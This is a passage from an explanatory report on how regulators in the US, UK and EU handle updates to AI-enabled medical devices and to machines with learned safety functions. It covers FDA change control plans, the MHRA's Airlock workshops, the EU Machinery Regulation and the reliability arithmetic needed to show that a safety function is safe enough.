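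If the company changes the device significantly outside the PCCP and wants to keep the plan, it has to include the plan again in the new submission. An official explained in the FDA webinar that an authorised plan applies only to the version of the device that the FDA reviewed with it. The agency says it will concentrate its review on what has changed most.

### Should manufacturers judge their own updates?

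One objection is that the manufacturer decides whether its own update is good enough. It collects the test images, pays the people who label them and runs the tests. It also has a reason to pass the update, because it has usually spent money on it and may have promised it to customers. The FDA sees none of the results before release unless it asks for them.

Manufacturers already do most of this without a PCCP, however. In an ordinary 510(k), the company designs and runs the tests, and the FDA mainly reviews what the company submits. The company also first decides whether a change needs a submission at all. A PCCP removes the outside review of the results before release. That review is valuable because a reviewer may notice an odd result in a subgroup or ask for another analysis, but it is not an independent test.

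In return, the FDA reviews the method before anyone knows the result, so the company can't choose acceptance criteria to suit a model it has already trained. In the example, a company without a plan might well have called version 3's measured loss of 1 point negligible.

The protection depends on how well the protocol is written. Numerical limits leave little room for interpretation, but the company still chooses which hospitals supply the new images, settles disagreements among the experts and decides whether a failed test had an unrelated cause. Repeated tests are a particular risk. A new version that is exactly 3 points less sensitive than the last one has a 2.5% chance of passing the sensitivity criterion by luck. If the company explained away each failure and tested the version five times on new images, the chance of at least one pass would be about 12%. A careful protocol would therefore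 specify in advance what justifies a repeat and who decides.

Records are supposed to make such behaviour visible. The company must produce the same information it would otherwise have submitted to the FDA, and keep it for the expected life of the device and at least two years after release. An inspector can then compare the plan with what the company did, including the tests that failed. But this works only if an inspector visits and knows enough statistics to see what is wrong. A ProPublica analysis that The FDA Group reported in September 2025 found that, since the start of the Trump administration, the FDA had lost more than 400 workers who support inspections. The device centre had lost more than 20% of its staff.

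Another weak point is that the FDA can authorise a company to judge its own updates without first checking the quality system on which that judgement depends. The FDA calls compliance with its quality rules "essential" for carrying out a plan. It must refuse approval of a class III device if the manufacturing methods or controls don't conform to those rules. But for a 510(k), the route that most devices with AI take, it may withhold clearance for non-compliance only if the failure is substantially likely to pose a serious risk to health. European notified bodies, by contrast, audit the quality system before they issue a certificate.

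Penalties help deter a company from knowingly releasing a failed version, because it could lose the right to sell the product. They are less useful against honest mistakes and wishful thinking. For example, a team that accidentally lets test images into the training data will get misleadingly good results and see no reason to report a problem.

The FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, the test methods and the performance that an update must reach, and that the label report the results and data for updates already made. Hospitals could compare the label with the summary as a further check. But companies may withhold trade secrets, and few hospitals have the time or expertise to check an update's statistics.

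The objection is therefore strongest where the outcome depends on judgement or where nobody is likely to inspect the records. It is much weaker for a routine retraining with strict numerical limits and new test images. Two improvements that the guidance does not require would help. An inexpensive one is for the company to send the FDA a short report of each test, including failures, when it releases an update. The agency would not have to approve the report, but it could notice a company that passes every time or often repeats its tests. The other is for an independent organisation to hold the test images and run the models, so that the company never handles the data used to test its update.

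## How have change plans worked in practice?

Few makers of AI devices have taken up the FDA's offer to approve changes in advance. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined the 794 AI devices that the agency authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). An earlier count, in *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, 2025), found plans for 15 (1.5%) of the 1,016 AI devices authorised up to the end of 2024.

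By the end of 2025, 55 AI devices had a change plan, about 4% of the 1,394 entries on the FDA's list at that point. The share is rising. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, puts it at 10.2% of new AI clearances across all specialties. In radiology, the specialty with by far the most AI devices, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* identified 34 with a plan. The FDA cleared 22 of these in 2025, about 9% of the 253 radiology AI products it cleared that year. The FDA's list had grown to 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, but the counts of plans stop at the end of 2025.

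All these figures are approximate because the FDA's records contain errors. Nine of the 34 radiology devices were listed in the agency's database as having no plan, but the researchers found from other documents that they did have one. In two other cases, the FDA recorded a plan by mistake and later sent a correction. A "no" in the database is still usually right, since so few devices have plans, but it doesn't prove that a particular product, such as GE's feeding-tube detector, lacks one.

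### Fibresolve, a plan in use

The Californian company Imvaria sells Fibresolve, which analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease of the lungs that doctors sometimes need a surgical biopsy to diagnose. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024 through the De Novo route, together with a PCCP. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes company staff, describes how Imvaria used the plan to produce version 2.

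Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can forcefully breathe out after a deep breath), and combines the two models' results. If the patient has no forced vital capacity measurement, the software uses version 1 alone. Under the plan, version 2 had to meet the original device's targets of a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. It also had to be non-inferior to version 1, with a margin of 10 percentage points.

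The company ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. It had used these patients to test version 1 but had not trained either version on them.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with IPF found, out of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without IPF correctly left unflagged, out of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

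Version 2 passed the test easily, though the test did not show that it was better than version 1. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, the hardest group to diagnose from a scan, both versions found only 11.8% of those with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF).

Doctors use Fibresolve before invasive tests, so a patient it misses can still have a biopsy. That makes the required sensitivity of 30%, which looks very low, easier to defend than the 10-point margin. The company based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1, which was 31% in the full group, 10 points below the measured 41%. A smaller first study would have had a wider interval and, by the same reasoning, justified a larger loss of sensitivity. A version with a sensitivity of 31% would find about a quarter fewer patients than version 1, and doctors probably would not call that equivalent.

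Testing both versions on the same patients made the comparison more precise, but the company already knew how version 1 had performed on them. The scans came from hospital and trial collections built up between 2005 and 2018, so the result provides little evidence of how version 2 handles images from the newest scanners. Reusing these 300 patients to choose between later versions would also make the test less independent.

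### What outsiders can see

The Fibresolve paper gives more detail than the public usually gets, although the company keeps the full architecture and training procedure secret. For most plans, a hospital has to rely on the FDA's public summary of the device. Dabek and colleagues checked the documents for 43 devices for four elements: the planned changes, the protocol for making them, an impact assessment, and a plan for notifying users. They found that 90% of the documents listed the planned changes and 83% described the protocol, but only 72% covered all four elements.

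Of the notification plans, 70% relied at least partly on the label or the instructions for use. Only a third included a message in the software itself, where a busy radiologist would be most likely to see it.

The summaries vary widely in how well they describe the change plans. The radiology review scored them from 0 to 8 for completeness, with an average of 5. It rated 26 of the 34 as specific about the planned changes and five as vague, and found no description of the plan in the other three. Two of those three are for Caption Guidance, which helps staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised that product with a plan in February 2020, almost three years before Congress wrote such plans into law. The third is for software from Acorn that turns scans into 3D models, and a description of its plan appeared only with a later submission.

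The summary for one version of MammoScreen BD, which assesses breast density, received the highest possible score. It describes monitoring at hospitals after release and alerts when an update deviates from the company's plan. Few summaries are this detailed. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reports that the summaries did not mention continuous monitoring or predefined levels of drift that would prompt retraining. This slightly overstates the lack of monitoring, since three products received credit for mentioning it in the paper's own scores. As with test results, companies may have given the FDA more than they published, so a low score doesn't prove that the plan is poor.

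### Has the FDA authorised a device that retrains itself?

Apparently, no marketed medical device updates its own model's weights during use without someone approving the new version. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for supervising adaptive medical AI, describes marketed devices as "generally locked" and says that later changes require controlled validation. The radiology review credited only the MammoScreen BD summary with a real-time update mechanism, and the researchers' explanation refers to the alerts, not to automatic retraining. One of the FDA's main categories for radiology image-processing software excludes adaptive algorithms.

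This evidence is fairly good for radiology and weaker elsewhere. The word "generally" allows exceptions, nobody has reviewed the plans in other specialties as closely, and a plan that the summary doesn't describe could in principle allow automatic updates. The answer also depends on how "self-updating" is defined. The iLet insulin system changes its settings for each user without anyone's approval, so on a broad definition the FDA has already authorised a self-updating device.

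### A British test for significant change

The UK's device regulator, the MHRA, supports PCCPs, but UK law made no formal provision for them when the MHRA began testing how they might work. In its AI Airlock programme, it works through regulatory problems with the developers of real products. On 11 February 2026 it brought together manufacturers, clinicians, academics and officials to discuss change plans and a draft test of whether a change is significant. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* summarises participants' opinions and is explicitly not MHRA policy.

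The draft test is a flowchart with three stages. The manufacturer first checks whether the change alters the intended purpose, then examines what has changed in the product and its model, and finally assesses the likely impact and works out the regulatory consequences.

| Stage | What delegates largely agreed on | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Going from adults to children, or from professional to lay users, is probably significant | Whether a new group of patients needs review if the stated purpose already covers "all patients" |
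| Product and model | New data to support a new population is usually significant; more data from a population already validated may not be | Whether continuous training means constant significant changes, and how to classify a reduction in human oversight |
| Impact | A change that raises the risk class needs a formal reassessment | How large an effect should trigger reassessment, and whether most changes need the regulator's involvement |

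On these criteria, the changes to the European collapsed-lung detector would rank much as they did under the MDR. Delegates also agreed that nobody can judge a change's significance from its technical details alone. For example, a shifted decimal point on a screen can badly mislead a doctor even though the model's weights are unchanged.

The third stage may be the hardest, because the manufacturer has to predict the impact of changes. Delegates thought that ISO 14971 was a workable way to assess safety in advance. They were less confident about assessing performance, which may fall only when the device is used with patients or working practices that differ from those in the test.

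### Three products

Dermosight, from DeepX AI, helps pharmacies triage skin lesions that may be cancer, with a clinician involved in the decision. UK datasets contain few images of darker skin, so the model may be less accurate for patients with darker skin even if its overall accuracy looks acceptable. Delegates supported, in principle, plans that let a company retrain a model to close such a gap, as long as its performance stays within fixed limits and its intended purpose doesn't change. They did not settle whether the company could use foreign or synthetic images when there are too few British ones. Synthetic images can amplify existing biases.

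DeepX also explored whether a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) could reduce, in stages, how often a clinician has to confirm the result. This might not change the model, but the MHRA warns in its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) that it could change the device's risks and even its classification. If it did, it would fall outside a PCCP under the delegates' criterion.

NHS Safe Summarisation uses a large language model to summarise health records for clinicians, who can edit the result. The same notes can produce different summaries, so testers have to measure how often a new version invents facts, omits important ones or gives them the wrong emphasis, rather than check that its output matches the old version's. Another AI model can help score the summaries, but it may share the first model's weaknesses and miss its errors.

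Delegates thought that a plan could probably cover small changes to the prompt, the instructions the model receives with each record. They thought switching to a different version of the underlying model was riskier and, in most cases, outside the scope of a plan. The NHS team's plan was more permissive. It covered changes of model and classed them as major or minor partly according to whether the old and new models belonged to the same family. Each type of change had its own trigger and evidence requirements. A person had to sign off each change, and it could not go ahead if the results missed the thresholds.

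The team used the same measures, such as the rate of invented facts, for testing updates and for routine monitoring. This is sensible because it lets them check whether an update performs as well in hospitals as it did in the test. There is no American plan to compare it with because, according to The Medical Futurist, the FDA had not authorised any device based on generative AI by September 2026.

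Eye2Gene, still a research tool, combines retinal scans with genetic data to help identify patients with rare inherited eye diseases. Scientists keep linking new genes to these diseases, so the product will have to cover more genes. Delegates agreed that adding a gene needs a reassessment if the original plan did not specify it or the evidence is inadequate. They did not agree on a general rule for when a new gene changes the intended use.

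Even with a clear rule, the evidence would be hard to get. Each hospital sees few such patients, and genetic tests can be slow and are often inconclusive. A fixed set of test cases also becomes less representative with every gene the company adds. But if the company updates the set, it loses its fixed basis for comparing versions.

The flowchart has the right questions in a sensible order, but it doesn't yet include the thresholds two assessors would need to reach the same answer. A similar problem arose in another part of the Airlock, when Panakeia improved PANProfiler Colorectal, its software for analysing slides of bowel tissue, without changing the intended purpose or risk class. The company concluded that existing rules could in principle handle the update, but the guidance did not say clearly whether such an improvement was significant. Depending on how cautious they are, manufacturers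 might resubmit every change or release one that deserved scrutiny.

The MHRA recommends guidance on significant change and statutory provisions for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Draft UK regulations, published while the agency was preparing the programme report, would give PCCPs a legal basis, but only for products overseen by an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body. PANProfiler would not qualify because the provisions exclude general laboratory tests.

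### One plan for several countries

A company that sells the same software in several countries would like one plan that all the regulators accept. The main attempt to make this possible is N90, the international regulators' document on PCCPs. The IMDRF (2026) reported in March that a public consultation had produced 143 comments from 10 stakeholders, and that the working group expected to submit the final draft at the forum's September meeting. The forum published the final version sooner, on 6 August, according to Al-Faruque's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (2026).

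N90 has the same three-part structure as the FDA's guidance and also requires changes to stay within the original intended purpose, but it covers only software. It isn't binding, and it doesn't define which types of change are acceptable.

Countries still differ in how they treat change plans. The IMDRF notes that some regulators may not accept plans at all, some may not allow local changes, and some may let a company make minor revisions to an approved plan without fresh authorisation. Countries also disagree about which changes need a review, so a change that belongs in the plan for one country may be unnecessary in the plan for another. Some countries let companies certify certain devices themselves, and others rely on approvals from abroad, so a regulator may have to decide whether to accept a plan it never examined.

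Canada's approach is similar to the American one. Health Canada wrote five guiding principles for PCCPs with the FDA and the MHRA in 2023, as Carvalho notes, and its own 2025 guidance on machine-learning devices lets manufacturers include a plan in a licence application. Japan has had a legal route called IDATEN since 2020, which is also open to devices without AI. Once the regulator has confirmed the change plan, the manufacturer must notify the authorities before making a planned change but doesn't need to apply for a new approval. The FDA, by contrast, may not see the records of an update until it asks for them or sends an inspector.

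### Why so few plans?

Nobody has established why uptake is low. Dabek and colleagues found that companies with different levels of experience had obtained plans, so the process does not seem limited to experts. They concluded that there must be barriers researchers have not yet identified.

One likely reason is that many companies expect little benefit. The 870 radiology AI devices in the scoping review account for only 1,080 submissions, and 740 of the devices have had just one. A company that doesn't expect to return to the FDA has no reason to pay for a plan. These figures somewhat understate how often companies return, because many of the devices are new and the researchers counted a renamed product as a new device.

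Carvalho reports 53,315 supplements for 1,678 class III devices with premarket approval, or about 32 each. Change plans could save those manufacturers a lot of paperwork, but hardly any of them sell AI. Only 21 of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's AI list came through premarket approval, according to IntuitionLabs.

A company also has to design tests early, for versions it has not built, while the savings come later and are uncertain. This work can delay the launch of the first version. The IMDRF suggests that a company worried about delay could leave the plan out of its first application and submit it with the first change that needs a review. This seems sensible for a small company. By then it has seen the product in use and knows better what it will want to change, though it has to go through one more full review before it can benefit from the plan.

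A plan can also cover only the changes a company foresees. Imvaria could predict that lung capacity would be a useful input for Fibresolve, since doctors already used it to assess the disease, but the developers of Eye2Gene cannot name a gene that nobody has yet linked to blindness. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* makes the same objection to the European Commission's proposal to introduce PCCPs into the MDR, arguing that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot anticipate changes when they apply. Companies could describe a class of future changes and the test each must pass, but the broader the class, the harder it is for a regulator to judge whether the test is adequate.

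National differences further reduce the value of a plan. Suppose a company's plan lets it release a retrained model in the United States immediately, but a European notified body needs 120 days to decide on and complete a review of the same change. The company must either maintain two versions for several months or delay the American release, in which case the plan saves it a submission but no time.

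Even so, use of PCCPs will probably keep growing in the United States, partly because the FDA has rejected an alternative. The Australian company Harrison.ai petitioned the agency to exempt some radiology AI from 510(k) review. The FDA refused and suggested that PCCPs could achieve some of the same aims, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency reasoned that a company with one clearance has not necessarily shown that it is good at developing such devices. This is a fair objection to a blanket exemption, but it also applies to PCCPs, under which the FDA trusts a company to judge its own updates.

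## How are machines with learned safety functions certified?

If diagnostic software fails to flag an X-ray, a radiologist still reads it later, but if a factory camera fails to detect a worker, a robot may hit that worker within a second. Industrial robots traditionally work behind a fence, and opening its gate stops them. A camera system with a learned component can replace the fence by detecting people and slowing or stopping the robot when somebody comes close.

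From 20 January 2027, the EU's rules for machines with learned safety functions will come from *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. It defines a safety function as one that serves to eliminate or reduce a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. For example, stopping a robot when a person approaches is a safety function, but finding the quickest path for the robot's arm is not, even if it also uses machine learning.

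### Two categories that always need a notified body

Most manufacturers assess their own machines. Annex I of the Regulation lists the exceptions. Part B covers 19 categories, including circular saws, metal presses and devices that detect people. Manufacturers of these products can do the assessment alone only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Part A covers six categories for which a notified body must take part, whatever standards the manufacturer follows.

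Two of the six, items 5 and 6, cover safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Item 5 is for safety components sold separately, such as a camera system that a factory adds to its robot. Item 6 is for systems that a manufacturer builds into its own machine.

A category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one of four other conditions. Machine learning in safety functions fits two of these well, a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. The other two, repeated accidents and repeated misuse of standards, require a track record that it barely has. The Commission can move categories between the two parts, so manufacturers might be able to assess these products themselves once good standards exist.

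Standards for safety features that use AI will probably take years to write. In January 2025, the Commission asked the European standards bodies to cover these features. Three months later, the bodies' representative knew of no machinery committee working specifically on the subject, according to the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025). By April 2026, a review of about 670 existing machinery standards was nearly complete. The Commission planned to restrict the legal effect of those that do not cover new requirements such as AI safety, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

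The manufacturer of a Part A product can choose between three routes, which have different consequences for a model that it later retrains.

| Route | What the notified body does | What happens after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Type-examination (module B), followed by the manufacturer's own production control (module C) | Examines the design and certifies that type of product | A change that may affect conformity needs an addition to the certificate |
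| Full quality assurance (module H) | Approves and monitors the manufacturer's system for design, production and testing | The outside check is mainly of the process that produced the new version |
| Unit verification (module G) | Examines each individual machine | Practical only for machines built singly or in small numbers |

Full quality assurance looks the most convenient for a company that retrains its model often, but the notified body examines the company's procedures more than the model, as it does in audits of class IIa medical software.

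For item 6, the notified body assesses only the built-in system, not the whole machine. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) confirms this reading, which follows the wording of the Regulation. This narrow scope keeps the assessment manageable but leaves an important part of the safety case to the manufacturer. Suppose a worker walks at 1.6 metres per second, the camera system takes 0.3 seconds to react and the robot takes another 0.5 seconds to stop. The worker covers about 1.3 metres in that time, so the system must detect people at least that far away. If the manufacturer fits a heavier tool and the robot now takes a full second to stop, the distance grows to about 2.1 metres, and the machine may no longer be safe even though the camera system is the same.

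### What the Regulation requires of behaviour that evolves

Annex III contains the health and safety requirements for machines. Several of them deal with self-evolving behaviour or with changes that a machine makes to itself:

- **Foreseeable evolution.** The risk assessment must include hazards that could arise later, as the machine's behaviour evolves in the way the manufacturer intends, if they are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale.
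- **Limits.** The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning.
- **Task and space.** The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- **Records.** The machine must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software, and the data must remain available for a year. A log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale must remain available for five years.
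- **Correction.** It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

If the camera system retrained itself every night on the day's images, its manufacturer would have to show that retraining could never make it miss people it used to detect. This would be very difficult, because a model that learns from recent data can get worse at handling older cases. The Regulation does not ban safety functions that learn during use, but its requirements are hard for them to meet. It is much easier to justify a robot that learns a faster way to stack boxes, as long as fixed limits on its speed and working space still apply.

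The ban on dangerous changes covers those made by the machine or its operators. A manufacturer that retrains the model must follow the rules of the chosen assessment route. The Regulation has no procedure like the FDA's for approving a series of changes in advance.

"Substantial modification" has yet another definition here. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must create a hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties, so the term matters most to factories that alter machines they have bought. The definition fits installing a stronger motor in a press better than retraining a camera. If the retrained camera misses more people, the risk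 has increased, but the obvious remedy is to restore the old model rather than add a guard.

After an accident, the records could show what went wrong, but the Regulation provides for them only so that a manufacturer can demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. It gives injured workers and union safety representatives no right to see them. Annex III sets no numerical limit on how often a machine-learning system that detects people may miss someone.

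### Does a frozen model "evolve"?

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so items 5 and 6 could cover only models that continue to learn after sale, or also locked models, whose weights are frozen after training. The narrower reading would exclude nearly all of today's products, since the vast majority of machine-learning models in use are locked, according to the testing company Intertek (2025). The consequences for a camera system with a locked model depend on how the manufacturer sells it.

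| Camera system with a frozen model | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sold separately to detect people | Part B: a notified body, unless harmonised standards cover everything | Part A: always a notified body |
| Built into the manufacturer's own robot | Not in Annex I: the manufacturer alone | Part A: always a notified body, for that system |

The reading hardly matters yet for the camera sold separately. The European Commission has confirmed that manufacturers of Part B products need an outside assessment when harmonised standards are incomplete, and standards for learned safety functions are still missing. But if the camera is built in, the reading determines whether anyone outside the company examines the system at all. It would be odd to require an outside assessment for a camera sold on its own but not for the same camera built into a robot, where its failure would be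 just as dangerous.

The wording favours the narrow reading. A frozen model does not evolve in the ordinary sense, and Annex III refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to intended evolution over its life. The history of the text also supports this reading, because both unions and industry apparently understood that the term made a difference. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Letter to Deputy Permanent Representatives* (2022) accepted the "self-evolving" wording but reported strong support among unions for the Commission's original definition, which would have matched the draft AI Act. *Industry calls on the EU legislators to respect NLF principles* (2023) treated "evolving behaviour" as a way to limit which products the rules cover, and asked for the same limit in the AI Act.

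Intertek argues in *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* that whether a system counts as self-evolving depends on what it can do, not on when it learns, so even a pre-trained model may qualify if it shows adaptive behaviour during operation. This doesn't settle much, because "adaptive" is vague too. If a frozen detector is adaptive because it responds differently to different images, then so is a thermostat, which responds differently to different temperatures. Intertek also sells testing services, so it stands to gain from a broad reading.

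The purpose of Part A provides a better argument for the broad reading. Frozen models also lack standards, and their risk assessment is also uncertain, mainly because nobody wrote down the rules they follow. Still, a court might well hold that legislators who wanted to cover all machine learning would have left out the word "self-evolving".

There was still no official interpretation in November 2026. The Commission's expert group had approved four chapters of a new, non-binding guide to the Regulation, on subjects such as cybersecurity and vibrations, but the drafting group had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

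Several industry associations listed the meaning of items 5 and 6 as a particular concern in *Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions*. They asked that outside assessment become mandatory no sooner than 24 months after the guide settles the matter. The ETUC opposed this delay because nobody knows when the guide will do so. It considers Annex I clear enough and says the Regulation requires a notified body whenever AI is part of a safety function. It also argues that notified bodies can qualify for this work without harmonised standards, by having their procedures reviewed, proving that their staff are competent and giving demonstrations on test models.

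The unions are right that a delay tied to an unfinished guide could last indefinitely, but Annex I seems less clear than they claim. The associations' complaint is fair, because a manufacturer that misreads the annex could sell machines illegally. A short official answer would help them more than a delay. The EU left the starting date unchanged when it amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026, so a cautious company with a learned safety function should probably plan for assessment by a notified body from January 2027.

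### Machinery leaves the AI Act's direct rules

That July amendment was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which also postponed the AI Act's requirements for medical devices. The omnibus kept medical devices in Section A of the Act's Annex I, whose products must meet the high-risk requirements directly, but moved machinery to Section B. The European Union said it moved machinery because the two laws overlapped and the rules needed to be simpler.

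The Commission must now add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, products that comply with the relevant AI Act standards will be presumed to conform to the new requirements.

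The amendment keeps the existing conformity assessment routes in response to industry feedback, according to a UK government memorandum, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 EM*. The memorandum also mentions calls to clarify that the rules do not cover household appliances and general automation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, describes the practical benefit as one conformity assessment instead of two. This probably overstates the saving, because the AI Act already placed its checks inside the assessment under the product law, and the notified bodies had agreed that a machinery body would not need a full AI Act designation as well. The main gain is that manufacturers will interpret one set of requirements, written for machines.

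*Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, published in Social Europe, presents the trade unions' case. In its example, a forklift truck that should brake automatically when a person steps out fails to recognise a worker, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model caused the failure. The article warns of a two-year gap without AI-specific law, and that the Commission may weaken the safeguards when it transfers them. It argues that standards cannot fill the gap because they explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one.

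There is a gap, but the move to Section B created little of it. The AI Act's own requirements for AI in products will not apply until 2 August 2028 either, so machinery would have had to wait just as long in Section A. The Machinery Regulation also has at least one comparable requirement, since Annex III already requires records of safety-related decisions for self-evolving systems. The fear that machinery will get a weaker version of the AI Act's requirements is more reasonable, because nobody has seen the final text.

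The unions also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude the forklift's brakes. Under the Omnibus, a component still counts if its purpose is to prevent injury or if its failure would endanger people, and emergency braking meets both tests. The Omnibus excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control, where safety is not involved. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), written before the Omnibus became law, gives a camera that detects people in a robot cell as an example of a safety component. It also counts a system meant only to save fuel as one if its failure could cause a fire.

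The forklift could fall outside the high-risk category for a different reason. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product law also requires an outside assessment, and the draft guidelines apply this to the machinery categories in Annex I. An ordinary forklift is not in Part B, and it is not in Part A either if its braking system uses a frozen model and "self-evolving" is read narrowly. The manufacturer would then need no notified body, and the new AI requirements of 2028 would not apply. The interpretation of "self-evolving", which is undefined, could therefore matter more to the worker in the unions' example than the move from Section A to Section B.

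### How reliable does a safety function have to be?

Whatever its legal category, the camera system has to stop the robot reliably enough. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with whether protective systems work when needed, even after a fault. Engineers start with a hazard, such as a robot arm that can crush a worker, and then determine how reliable the protective function must be.

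ISO 13849, a widely used standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, assigns each safety function a required performance level from a (the lowest) to e (the highest). The level depends on whether the injury could be serious, whether people are exposed often or for long, and whether they can usually get out of the way. If a robot could crush a worker, people enter its area often and it moves slowly enough for them to step aside, its stop function needs level d. If it moves too fast for them to step aside, the function needs level e.

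Each level limits the average rate of dangerous failures, meaning those that leave the function unable to protect anyone. A camera that stops the robot for no reason has also failed, but safely. The last column below shows how many hours of operation without a dangerous failure it would take to show, from experience alone and with 95% confidence, that a function meets each limit.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Failure-free hours needed |
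|---|---|---|
| a | Fewer than 100 | 30,000 |
| b | Fewer than 10 | 300,000 |
| c | Fewer than 3 | 1 million |
| d | Fewer than 1 | 3 million |
| e | Fewer than 0.1 | 30 million |

Makers of conventional safety systems do not have to wait that long, because they can calculate the rate from known failure data for relays, sensors and other parts. They also often use two channels. DGUV Test, the testing and certification organisation of the German statutory accident insurers, explains that the second channel keeps the machine safe if the first fails, and that fault detection then brings the machine to a safe state. Software does not wear out, so developers instead specify what it must do, review the code and test it against the specification.

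Neither method is enough for a learned person detector. The hardware can work perfectly while the model misses a worker kneeling behind a pallet. Nobody can fully specify what a person looks like in pixels, which is why the company used machine learning. DGUV Test noted that ISO 13849 and the related standards IEC 62061 and IEC 61508 contained no specific requirements for AI at the time it wrote. DGUV Forum (2025), the accident insurers' journal, concludes that classical methods cannot provide a rigorous safety proof for AI systems. The calculations in an AI system are deterministic, but tiny changes in conditions can make its behaviour look random from outside.

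### Three million hours without a failure

If design analysis cannot prove that the detector is safe enough, the company could try to show it from experience. Assume that dangerous failures happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then:

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5% at the highest rate allowed. For level d, that rate is one per million hours:

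T = ln(20) / λ = 3.0 / 0.000001 = about 3 million hours

A single machine would need to run continuously for 342 years to accumulate the required 3 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 machines could do it in 3,000 hours each, or about four months of continuous operation. One dangerous failure would raise the required total to about 4.7 million hours.

A good system can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is half the permitted one, it has only a 22% chance of running for 3 million hours without a failure. Its failure rate would have to be a tenth of the permitted one to raise that chance to about 74%.

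Hours are also a poor measure of experience for a person detector, because it has nothing to detect while the area is empty. If someone enters each cell once a week, 3 million hours include only about 18,000 entries. Even if the system detected all of them, its true miss rate could be about 1 in 6,000. In a factory with ten entries an hour, that rate would mean almost 1,700 misses per million hours, whereas level d allows fewer than one.

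The same arithmetic applies to a test on recorded entries. With ten entries an hour, the system may miss no more than one in 10 million, and showing this would take 30 million entries without a miss. A system with a perfect score on 10,000 recordings could still have a miss rate 3,000 times the limit. The calculation treats each entry as one chance to detect a person, although a camera takes many images as someone approaches and the system may detect them in a later one. The extra images help less than they seem to, because whatever hid the person in one image, such as dim light or a dark coat, is probably still there in the next.

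Retraining puts the whole record in doubt, because the 3 million hours were recorded with the old weights. The new version may be better on average and still miss a kind of worker that the old one always detected. If the 1,000 machines each run for 4,000 hours a year, the fleet takes nine months to build a new record. A company that retrains once a year would therefore have enough evidence for its current version for only three months of the year.

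The company can recover part of the old evidence by saving the camera images and running the new version on them. It can also run the new version on working machines while only the old version can stop them, so that no worker depends on an unproven model. Both methods help find new mistakes. But old recordings reflect old conditions and become a less independent test each time developers reuse them, and running both versions side by side still takes nine months.

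### Keeping the learned part inside fixed limits

Engineers usually avoid relying on the learned part for safety. They put a conventional monitor around it, with a few simple rules that they can specify and test. For example, a learned program may plan how a robot arm picks up boxes, while a separate safety controller measures the arm's speed and position. If the arm moves too fast or leaves its permitted area, the controller cuts the power, so the arm is stopped even if the learned program makes a mistake.

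In this arrangement, the evidence for safety concerns the monitor, so the manufacturer can retrain the planner without producing that evidence again, provided that every movement within the limits is safe. The planner also does not ensure a safety function, which should keep it out of items 5 and 6. The arrangement fits the requirement in Annex III that a machine stay within its defined task and movement space. It reduces performance somewhat, because the limits have to be strict enough for the worst plan the model could produce.

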